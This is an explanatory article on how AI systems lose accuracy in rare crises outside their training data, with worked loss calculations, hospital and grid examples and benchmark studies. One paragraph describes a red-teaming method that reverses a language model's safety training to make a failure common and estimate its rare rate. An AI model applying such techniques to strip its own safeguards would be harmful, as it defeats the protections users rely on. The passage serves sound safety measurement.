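# Brittleness of AI Systems in Rare Crises Outside Their Training Data

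## Why crises are hard for systems trained on ordinary data

Most AI systems learn from records of the past. A hospital risk model learns from earlier patients, and an electricity demand model learns from earlier days. Nearly all of those records come from ordinary conditions because crises are rare. A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions leave the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of situations in the data it learned from. Pandemics, wars, market panics and grid emergencies may push a system far outside that distribution just when a wrong output can do the most damage.

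In AI safety writing, this worry goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed "robustness to distributional shift" as one of five research problems. The goal was for systems in unfamiliar conditions to often perform well, and to give some signal when they perform badly. One example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which makes many mistakes on noisy speech and often assigns them high confidence. The paper covered any change of setting, including an office-cleaning robot working on a factory floor. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) emphasised tail events, which are rare and extreme. It called for systems that can endure once-in-a-century shocks, and for tests with shifts severe enough to challenge people too.

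### What a low error rate promises

A developer starts with past cases, each of which pairs an input (a patient's readings, say) with an outcome (whether the patient got worse). The learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average error over those cases is small. The developer then measures the error on other cases from the same source, which the algorithm never used. If both sets are random draws from one distribution and the second set is large, its average error will be close to the average error on future draws from that distribution. On draws from a different distribution, the error may be higher, lower or the same, and the developer can't tell which from the test score.

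Averaging also affects what the model learns. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. Suppose, for illustration, that a model errs on 2% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones, and that unusual cases make up 1% of the data. Its average error is only 2.4%. Halving the error on unusual cases would improve that average by just 0.2 points, so training gives it little weight. If unusual cases then grow to 30% of the total, the average error rises to 13.4%, even though the model has not changed.

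### Changed inputs, changed frequencies, changed relations

That example involves one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those in which it is used. Statisticians split the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, *p*(*x*, *y*), into two factors and distinguish kinds of shift by which factor changes. The split can be *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*), the frequency of each input times the chance of each outcome given that input, or *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x*|*y*), the frequency of each outcome times the chance of each input given that outcome.

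| Kind of shift | Technical name | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Covariate shift | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y*\|*x*) |
| Changed frequency of outcomes | Label shift, or prior probability shift | *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x*\|*y*) |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Concept shift, or concept drift | *p*(*y*\|*x*) | *p*(*x*), in the simplest version |

In March 2020, a hospital risk score faced all of these changes at once. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which raises an alert when a patient's record suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Hospitals had cancelled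 planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if each reading still meant the same thing, the model was now receiving a different mix of readings. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though there were fewer patients.

The frequency of outcomes also changed. During the first wave, more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients went to intensive care or died. Suppose a score that predicts such deterioration was trained on wards where 5% of patients deteriorated, and it gives one patient a 20% risk. If the base rate has since risen to 25%, that patient's risk is about 61%, because the baseline odds of deterioration have risen more than sixfold and the patient's own odds rise by the same factor. The score may still rank patients in the right order, but its probabilities are far too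 low. This correction works only if deteriorating patients look the same as they did before.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a fever that had once pointed towards bacterial sepsis could come from the new virus instead, so the same input implied a different outcome. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives this change as the reason the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020. The evidence for that explanation is thin. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, and Wong and colleagues confirmed that alerts had multiplied, but they did not measure whether the alerts were wrong. Some of the increase may have been a correct response to sicker patients.

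The ambiguity matters because each kind of shift needs a different repair. A developer can reweight the old cases for changed inputs and rescale the probabilities for changed frequencies, as above. A changed relation requires new cases with known outcomes, which take time to arrive. Because *p*(*y*|*x*) involves outcomes that nobody has seen yet, Amodei and colleagues call the assumption that it has stayed fixed very strong and untestable. Even changed inputs and changed frequencies cannot be told apart using the data alone under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). So in the first weeks of a crisis, a hospital can detect a shift but cannot tell which kind it is.

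### Rare events and events without precedent

A severe flu season is rare, but a hospital's records probably contain a few, which a developer can use to train and test a system in advance. The developer can't do this for a new virus, because the records contain no cases of it.

If the data include crisis-like cases, the developer can give each of them more weight during training, using the ratio of their expected frequency in use to their frequency in the records. Cases that form 1% of the records and 30% of expected use would each count thirty times. The result then depends heavily on a few patients and their peculiarities. Amodei and colleagues note that the uncertainty of such estimates becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the old and new distributions are close together. If the records contain no such cases, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The model must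 then extrapolate beyond its training data, and its output depends more on its mathematical form than on any evidence. It is also unclear what a "changed relation" would mean, since there is no old relation to compare with. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that existing measures of such a change are ill-defined in this case, and proposes new ones.

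Ordinary testing does not rule out dangerous inputs. *Safety Cases* (2024) observes that such an input can be missing from every test and still turn up in use, because a system meets many more cases in use than in testing.

Whether a crisis is represented in the training data often depends on how one describes it. Financial crises occur about once in 43 years, according to Danielsson's *AI and financial stability* (2025), so data on them are scarce. According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), the same few underlying vulnerabilities cause every financial crisis, but the details are unique each time. In 2008 the key channel was subprime mortgages inside structured credit products, and the authorities learned only afterwards that those were the data to watch. A model trained on earlier panics would have had no examples of that channel. Similarly, Finlayson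 and colleagues recount that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, tracked seasonal flu well but missed the H1N1 pandemic completely.

### How an honest error becomes a catastrophe

A system can fail in a crisis without malice or a wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful, unexpected results. Their example of a failure under changed conditions is an automated agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that one region is short of power.

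Suppose an AI agent manages a power grid, and a storm damages meters in one region. The remaining readings resemble those of a shortage in the training data. The agent's estimate of demand is wrong, but it reports high confidence, so no alarm reaches an operator. A second learned component checks whether the extra power is safe to send, but it was trained on the same ordinary years and may also fail without warning. If it does, the agent sends the power, a line overloads and drops out, and its load moves to neighbouring lines that the storm has already weakened. The agent's goal throughout was to keep the lights on, but its response spreads the damage beyond the local outage that the storm alone might have caused.

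Two features of a system's surroundings, feedback and tight connections to other systems, largely drive that sequence. Feedback occurs when a system's action changes the conditions it reads next. In the Flash Crash of 2010, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, and the resulting loop wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) address connections between systems in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, using a game-theoretic model to argue that AI amplifies weaknesses finance already has, such as heavy borrowing and scarce cash. In their account, this happens through speed, shared data and the incentive to act as others act, and it makes crises faster and more severe.

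### The argument in premises

A recent statement of the worry comes from Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, who write about electricity, transport and other critical infrastructure. AI handles the uncertainty that statistics can represent, they argue, and struggles with cascading failures and surprises that exceed its training assumptions. They reason from crisis research and safety standards rather than from measured failures. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

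1. A learned system becomes less accurate when conditions shift away from its training distribution.
2. Crises are shifts of this kind.
3. An error costs most in a crisis.
4. Correction and fallback (whatever takes over when the AI system stops or someone switches it off) are weakest in a crisis.
5. Therefore the harm from AI error concentrates in crises.

Each premise can fail separately. The loss of accuracy is the easiest to check, by measuring both the system and the alternative before and after a change. The National Academies report that a racing drone with a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions won easily once the course changed a little. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 language models and found that high ordinary accuracy on safety decisions did not imply low brittleness. But some changes do no harm. The hospital study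 *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that models carried over from academic to community hospitals but not the other way round, and that an upgrade to one blood test produced no data shift at all. Loss of accuracy is therefore a tendency whose strength depends on the system and the change.

A crisis is a shift for a particular AI system only if the system's inputs, or the outcomes for given inputs, differ measurably from those in its training data. A bank run, for example, does not change the X-rays in a fracture clinic. A crisis may also involve little shift if it closely resembles earlier ones in the training data. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that disasters can arise even in an unchanging environment, when a system misjudges how likely or how bad an event is. If so, some catastrophic errors involve no shift, and a detector of shifts would miss them.

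To show that errors matter more in a crisis, we need to compare the damage similar errors do in calm and stressed conditions. In April 2013 hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, automated analysis rated the report reliable, which may have contributed to a $136 billion loss in the Dow Jones that reversed within three minutes. A market already short of buyers might not have recovered so fast. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that a cyberattack on a calm day is a costly incident, but one that hits when the system is already under stress can become systemic. Everyday errors are far more common, though, and together they could do more harm than a few terrible ones.

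Evidence is mixed on whether people can correct an AI system or take over from it in a crisis. Under pressure, people's attention narrows and they make more misjudgements, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge. Their skills may also have faded before the crisis. In the simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human capability settles at 0.127 on a scale of 0 to 1 when a highly capable AI is always available, and at 0.346 when outages remove it a quarter of the time. These figures come from a model, and records of real operators taking over would be stronger evidence. One such record, from Michigan, is fairly encouraging. Nurses noticed the problem, and the hospital paused the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission.

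Sceptics question whether the argument should treat "AI" as a single category. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated experiments on two designs. Algorithms that learn by trial and error were prone to behaviour like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to it, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* also says that AI may stabilise or destabilise the financial system, depending on factors including its objectives and the severity of the shock.

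Showing that an AI system's harm is concentrated in crises would require counts of the harm it causes in ordinary times and in crises, and few such counts exist. Choosing between the system and human decision-makers would also require the humans' record. Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue strongly that brittleness in crises is a concern, acknowledge that groups of people had great difficulty with the 2008 financial crisis and with COVID-19. If human error rises as steeply as machine error in a crisis, harm will be concentrated in crises whoever decides, and that alone is no reason to prefer human decision-makers.

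## Weighting errors by what they cost

Overall accuracy gives an error on a quiet afternoon the same weight as an error during a blackout. To find out where the harm lies, a decision-maker needs the expected loss, which multiplies three quantities for each condition and adds up the results:

*L* = Σₖ *f*ₖ × *e*ₖ × *c*ₖ

Here *f*ₖ is how often condition *k* occurs, *e*ₖ is the system's error rate in that condition, and *c*ₖ is the average cost of one such error. The cost can be measured in money, lives or hours of lost service, as long as every condition uses the same unit. If every error costs 1, the formula gives the ordinary average error rate.

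Researchers still mostly report measures that ignore how much harm each error does. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences. Accuracy tracks expected loss only if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. In prostate cancer screening, a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to needless treatment with lasting side effects, yet accuracy counts them equally.

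Consider an invented model that makes one decision an hour, all year, and meets 10 hours of crisis.

| Condition | Hours per year | Error rate | Errors | Cost per error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,750 | 1% | 87.5 | 1 | 87.5 |
| Crisis | 10 | 20% | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Whole year | 8,760 | 1.02% | 89.5 | – | 2,087.5 |

The overall error rate is 1.02%, barely above the ordinary rate, but the crisis hours account for about 96% of the loss. Cutting the crisis error rate from 20% to 19% would reduce the loss by 100 units, more than removing every ordinary error would. But it would lower the overall error rate by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so a developer who chooses between models by overall error would probably not notice the improvement.

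### Separating stakes from brittleness

The 96% does not show that the model is brittle. If the model erred in only 1% of crisis hours, as it does in ordinary ones, high stakes alone would still make the crisis loss 100 units out of 187.5, or about 53%. Brittleness adds the other 1,900 units of crisis loss.

The ratio of crisis loss to ordinary loss is the product of the ratios for frequency (10 to 8,750, or 1 to 875), error rate (20 to 1) and cost (1,000 to 1), which is about 23 to 1. At this frequency, crises account for more than half the loss whenever the error-rate ratio times the cost ratio exceeds 875. The next table shows the share of the year's loss that falls in crisis hours under other assumptions.

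| Crisis error rate | Crisis error costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no brittleness) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 2% | 19% | 70% | 96% |

If a crisis error is only ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, even this very brittle model does four fifths of its harm on ordinary days. That ratio is often the number people know least about, so it is worth trying several values before deciding where to spend money on improvements.

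Costs also affect when a system should act on a warning. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the probability of trouble passes 10%. If a miss costs 99 times as much in a crisis, the threshold drops to 1%. A hospital or grid operator that keeps its ordinary threshold will then ignore warnings it should act on, even if the model's probabilities are still correct. Flores and colleagues prove the general rule for well-calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often events occur. Where the costs are uncertain, they propose averaging the loss over a plausible range of cost ratios. Their analysis assumes that outcomes are as frequent in use as in training, but a crisis may well change how often they occur.

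### Comparing with the alternative

Even an AI system that errs in 20% of crisis hours still cuts the crisis loss from 3,000 units to 2,000 if the people it replaces err in 30% of them. Safety regulators have long used a similar principle, which *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calls "no worse than the existing system". Versions of it exist in transport safety and in the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on "substantial equivalence".

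The comparison has to cover ordinary and crisis hours separately. If people err in 3% of ordinary hours and 10% of crisis hours, their overall error rate is about 3%, three times the model's. But their errors cause a loss of 1,262.5 units, while the model's cause 2,087.5, so the model does about 65% more harm despite its lower overall error rate. Using the model in ordinary hours and people in crises would reduce the loss to 1,087.5 units, provided that someone recognises the crisis in time and the people have kept their skills.

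The AI should also be compared with the alternative that would actually be available. In a pandemic, that may be an exhausted night shift with twice the usual number of patients, a simple rule, or nobody. A human error rate from a calm week is a poor guide to how well that alternative would perform, just as the AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its performance in a crisis.

### Measures for the worst cases

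Expected loss treats one loss of 1,000 as equal to a thousand losses of 1. That suits an organisation that can absorb a year of heavy losses. A utility or hospital that could not recover from one very large loss needs a measure of the worst cases.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. A related measure, value at risk, is the cut-off where that share begins. For a loss *L* and a share *α*, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that works even when many cases have the same loss:

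CVaR = min over *t* of { *t* + (1/*α*) × E[(*L* − *t*)₊] }

The subscript plus means that losses below *t* count as zero excess. In the worked example, the worst 1% of the year is 87.6 hours. On average, two of those hours have a loss of 1,000 and the rest have a loss of 1. The best *t* is 1, which is also the value at risk, and the formula gives 1 + 100 × (2 × 999 / 8,760), or about 23.8. The average loss over all hours is 0.24. If each crisis error had a loss of a million, the conditional value at risk would rise to about 23,000, but the value at risk, which banks relied on before the 2008 crisis, would still be 1.

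Conditional value at risk also gives some protection against distribution shift. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) explains that it equals the highest average loss that reweighting the cases can produce if no case's weight is multiplied by more than 1/*α*. At *α* = 1%, a low value therefore guarantees a low average loss under any change that makes no case more than 100 times as common. The guarantee does not cover a new kind of crisis, because a case missing from the data has no weight to multiply. The estimate is also less certain than an ordinary average. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) computes it by averaging the largest losses in the test data, so at 1% it uses only 100 of 10,000 test cases.

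Worst-group error is simpler. The tester groups the cases in advance, such as into ordinary hours, storms and heatwaves, and reports the highest error rate of any group. In the worked example it is 20%. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image and language models to reduce the loss of their worst group. This failed at first because large networks fitted every training example perfectly, leaving no training loss to reduce in any group. With stronger limits on how closely the networks fitted the data, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points and average accuracy stayed high.

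Worst-group error is the better measure when testers can name the dangerous conditions and have enough cases of each, because it shows where to repair the system or switch it off. It does not require estimates of how much harm each error does, but it can draw attention to a group whose errors hardly matter. Dividing conditions more finely also leaves fewer cases in each group. In data from wearable sensors, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) found that the share of use supported by too little data could grow sharply as the definitions of operating conditions became more realistic.

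Conditional value at risk is the better measure when the tester can assign a loss to each case but doesn't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) shows its weakness, which is that the worst cases include those caused by chance as well as those caused by dangerous conditions. A demand forecaster that makes a few large errors at random may get the same value as one that fails in every heatwave, although a heatwave plan could help only with the second.

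### Why a clean record proves little

All these measures need an error rate for crises, and a low one is hard to prove. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. Drug-safety specialists use this rule for side effects that no trial patient had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug without a certain side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 1 in 500.

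Showing that the model in the worked example has a crisis error rate below 1% requires 300 crisis hours without an error. At 10 crisis hours a year, that takes 30 years. Even at a 1% error rate, crises would still account for about half the loss. Reducing their share to 10% requires an error rate near 0.1%, which would take about 300 years of evidence to show.

The real wait is longer because hours within one crisis are not independent. If a model handles the first hour of a storm, it will probably handle the second, which resembles the first. In the extreme case, each crisis counts as one trial, and the operator needs 300 crises. Ten similar sites could collect 300 crisis hours in three years, but much of that gain disappears if the same storm hits them all. The trials must also be drawn at random from the conditions of use, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026)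 notes that existing test cases often are not.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) is the classic calculation of how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, which is the 3/*n* rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

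That is the best case, with no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries and crashes happen often enough that a few million failure-free miles could be a sufficient test.

Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, but warned that very strict standards might prevent deployment on that scale. A larger fleet helps much less with crises, because 10,000 cars in one flooded city cover many miles but experience only one flood. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in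 *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing environments can break both assumptions.

Developers therefore often test dangerous scenarios deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. This finds faults faster, but Zhao and colleagues caution that finding more faults may not make a system much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a few five-year bugs might do more good than fixing many of these. That comparison weighs faults by frequency, and the harm each failure does can change the result. A 5,000-year bug that does 1,000 times as much harm per failure as a five-year bug contributes the same expected harm.

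### Equal scores, unequal behaviour under stress

Even a very large ordinary test may fail to distinguish a model that will cope in a crisis from one that won't. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

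The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In a standard epidemic model, *β* is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine that difference but not the two numbers separately. Growth of 10% a day fits *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.15 with *D* = 20 equally well. The first pair implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and which one the training process returned depended on its starting point. Additional test data from the same early weeks would do little to identify the right pair, but outside evidence on how long patients stay infectious would help.

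They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. On the standard test the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its rank on the harder images. But the 56-point drop in average accuracy was far larger than the differences between copies. On a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. In this experiment, picking the best copy would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

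The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients, varying the random start and one component of the network. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of detection. They then altered the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread out, which showed that the versions relied to different degrees on hospital routine. An overwhelmed hospital may well change when it takes blood and which tests it orders. Because the versions differed, a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a supplier retrains the model, the hospital needs a new result, even if the design and data are the same.

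### Estimating rare failures from limited tests

Recent work has made some rare failures much easier to measure. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a failure rate near 1 in 100,000 with a 10% relative error takes about 10 million independent runs by plain sampling. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated rates that low from about 1,000 labelled runs, plus an unlabelled scan that takes little compute. They reversed the effect of a language model's safety training and kept pushing in the same direction, past the original model, until the failure became common. They then measured the failure rate at that point and extrapolated back. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference values. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities and a failure that the tester has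 already defined.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small test sets to forecast failures among the far larger number of queries a model receives in use. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. They assumed that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, so their method can predict a one-in-90,000 failure under ordinary conditions but gives no basis for a forecast when the queries change.

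Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examine how much ordinary evidence should count after conditions change. In their numerical example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 winter scenarios without failure and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most cautious assumptions consistent with that belief, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. When ordinary conditions give way to a crisis, an assessor usually has reason to believe that the new conditions are worse, so the old record should count for even less.

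None of these methods covers a type of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that the next run will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound falls as new kinds of failure stop appearing, and it stays valid however often the tester checks it before deciding to stop. On records of real sessions with AI coding agents, the method took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below 10%. It can allow for tasks becoming more or less common between testing and use, but only if the ratio of the two frequencies has an upper limit and the tester knows the ratio for each task, which nobody does for a crisis without precedent.

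Their bound covers the probability of an unseen failure but not the harm it could do. Li and colleagues observe that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm. But an operator can limit the harm directly. If a grid agent cannot switch more than a fixed amount of power without a person's approval, and the approval step works under stress, the harm from any one error has a ceiling. Multiplying that ceiling by the bound on the failure probability gives a bound on the expected harm.

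## Measuring accuracy loss on shifted data

The expected-loss formula requires an error rate for each condition, but the rate for a crisis is usually unknown. As the closest substitute, researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses under smaller changes. They freeze the model so that it cannot adapt and score it on held-out cases from the original source. They then collect cases from a different time, place or source, label them by the same rules, and score the model again. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy loss for that shift.

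### The early benchmarks

Most of the early experiments used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers under almost no shift. They built a second test set, ImageNetV2, from photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and checked by paid workers who followed the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which made its error rate about 1.6 times as high.

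To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)]

Here *S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ are the distributions behind them. The last bracket is chance, which explains about one point with 10,000 images. The first is overfitting to the old test set, a plausible cause because developers had spent years tuning models on the same images. But overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, and they tended to lose slightly less accuracy than older ones. That leaves the middle bracket, the difference between *D* and *D*′, which the researchers had worked hard to make identical. The new images were a little harder, and when the researchers rebuilt the new set from only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned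 almost exactly to its original level.

Other benchmarks changed the images on purpose. ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released the same year, applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that arise in real work. In the satellite task, models train on images taken between 2002 and 2013, and their score comes from images taken between 2016 and 2018 in the world region where they do worst. In the wildlife task, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, where the angle, lighting and background differ. In the hospital task, models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, using slides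 from a new hospital that stains and scans its samples differently.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a model's accuracy on shifted data often closely tracks its accuracy on ordinary data. They plotted one against the other for more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. On several benchmarks the points fell close to a straight line when both axes were stretched near 0% and 100%. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the satellite images. The fit was looser for the wildlife cameras, at 88% for models that were first trained on ImageNet and 54% for models that were not.

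For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had already given the line in plain percentages:

new accuracy = 1.11 × ordinary accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% ordinary accuracy should therefore score about 69% on the new images, and one with 70% should score about 58%. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, raised accuracy on both sets of images, but the models stayed on the same line. Under shifts like these, the model with the best ordinary score will usually also be the best in the new conditions, although it will still lose accuracy.

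Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that a line fitted to other models predicts from its ordinary score. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. It scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts about 50.2%, so its effective robustness was about 6 points. It still lost about 7 points between the two tests. Positive effective robustness means only that a model lost less accuracy than others with similar ordinary scores.

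### Why CLIP did better

CLIP's advantage was much larger on drawings and sketches. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the number of images, the use of captions and the training objective as the main causes, and concluded that the training distribution explained most of the gain. A training distribution may help because its breadth teaches the model features that work anywhere, or because it already contains test images that are supposed to be unfamiliar to the model.

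Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that a web collection used to train CLIP models contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard sketch test. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. They then removed 8.3 million images from the web collection, each closer to some test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would have scored about 14%, so the retrained CLIP still had roughly 30 points of effective robustness.

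A year later, some of the same researchers and others found a gap in that argument. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) showed that the cleaned data still held at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions that were not close copies of test images. The team trained CLIP on 57 million photographs and almost nothing else. This model averaged 22% accuracy on renditions, against 41% for a CLIP model trained on an equally large random sample of the web. The two models scored 37% and 38% on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the first model's accuracy on renditions to 40%.

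The two experiments are compatible because CLIP needed sketches in its training data, but not the particular sketches it was tested on. Some ability carried over from photographs alone, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. This suggests that broad training data help most in a crisis when they include events of the same general kind. Data from the web probably include many flooded streets, but they may not include the output of a half-broken flood gauge.

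### Where the line breaks or reverses

On the hospital task, Miller and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A hospital could not have used the ordinary scores to decide which of these models to buy, which is another example of the underspecification problem.

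Better accuracy on ordinary data sometimes goes with worse accuracy on shifted data, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. This can happen when a model relies on shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. Relying on the tube raises accuracy on those records but is dangerous for undiagnosed patients, who don't have one yet.

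An average can hide such reversals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays from four sources and tested on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Models that were more accurate on ordinary data also tended to be more accurate on the shifted data, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to find a subset of test images on which this relation reversed. The subset contained 55,000 images, over three quarters of the total, and had a correlation of −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart.

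Because the algorithm searched for reversals, the size of that subset is weak evidence of how often a typical hospital would meet one. But the finding is not just an artefact of the search. The researchers checked the correlation on models that had played no part in choosing the images, and random subsets kept the positive relation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no relation either way, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The share of data that could show a reversal varied widely between benchmarks. It was about half for a set of online comments but only 6% for a set of sketches.

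### Measurements on current models

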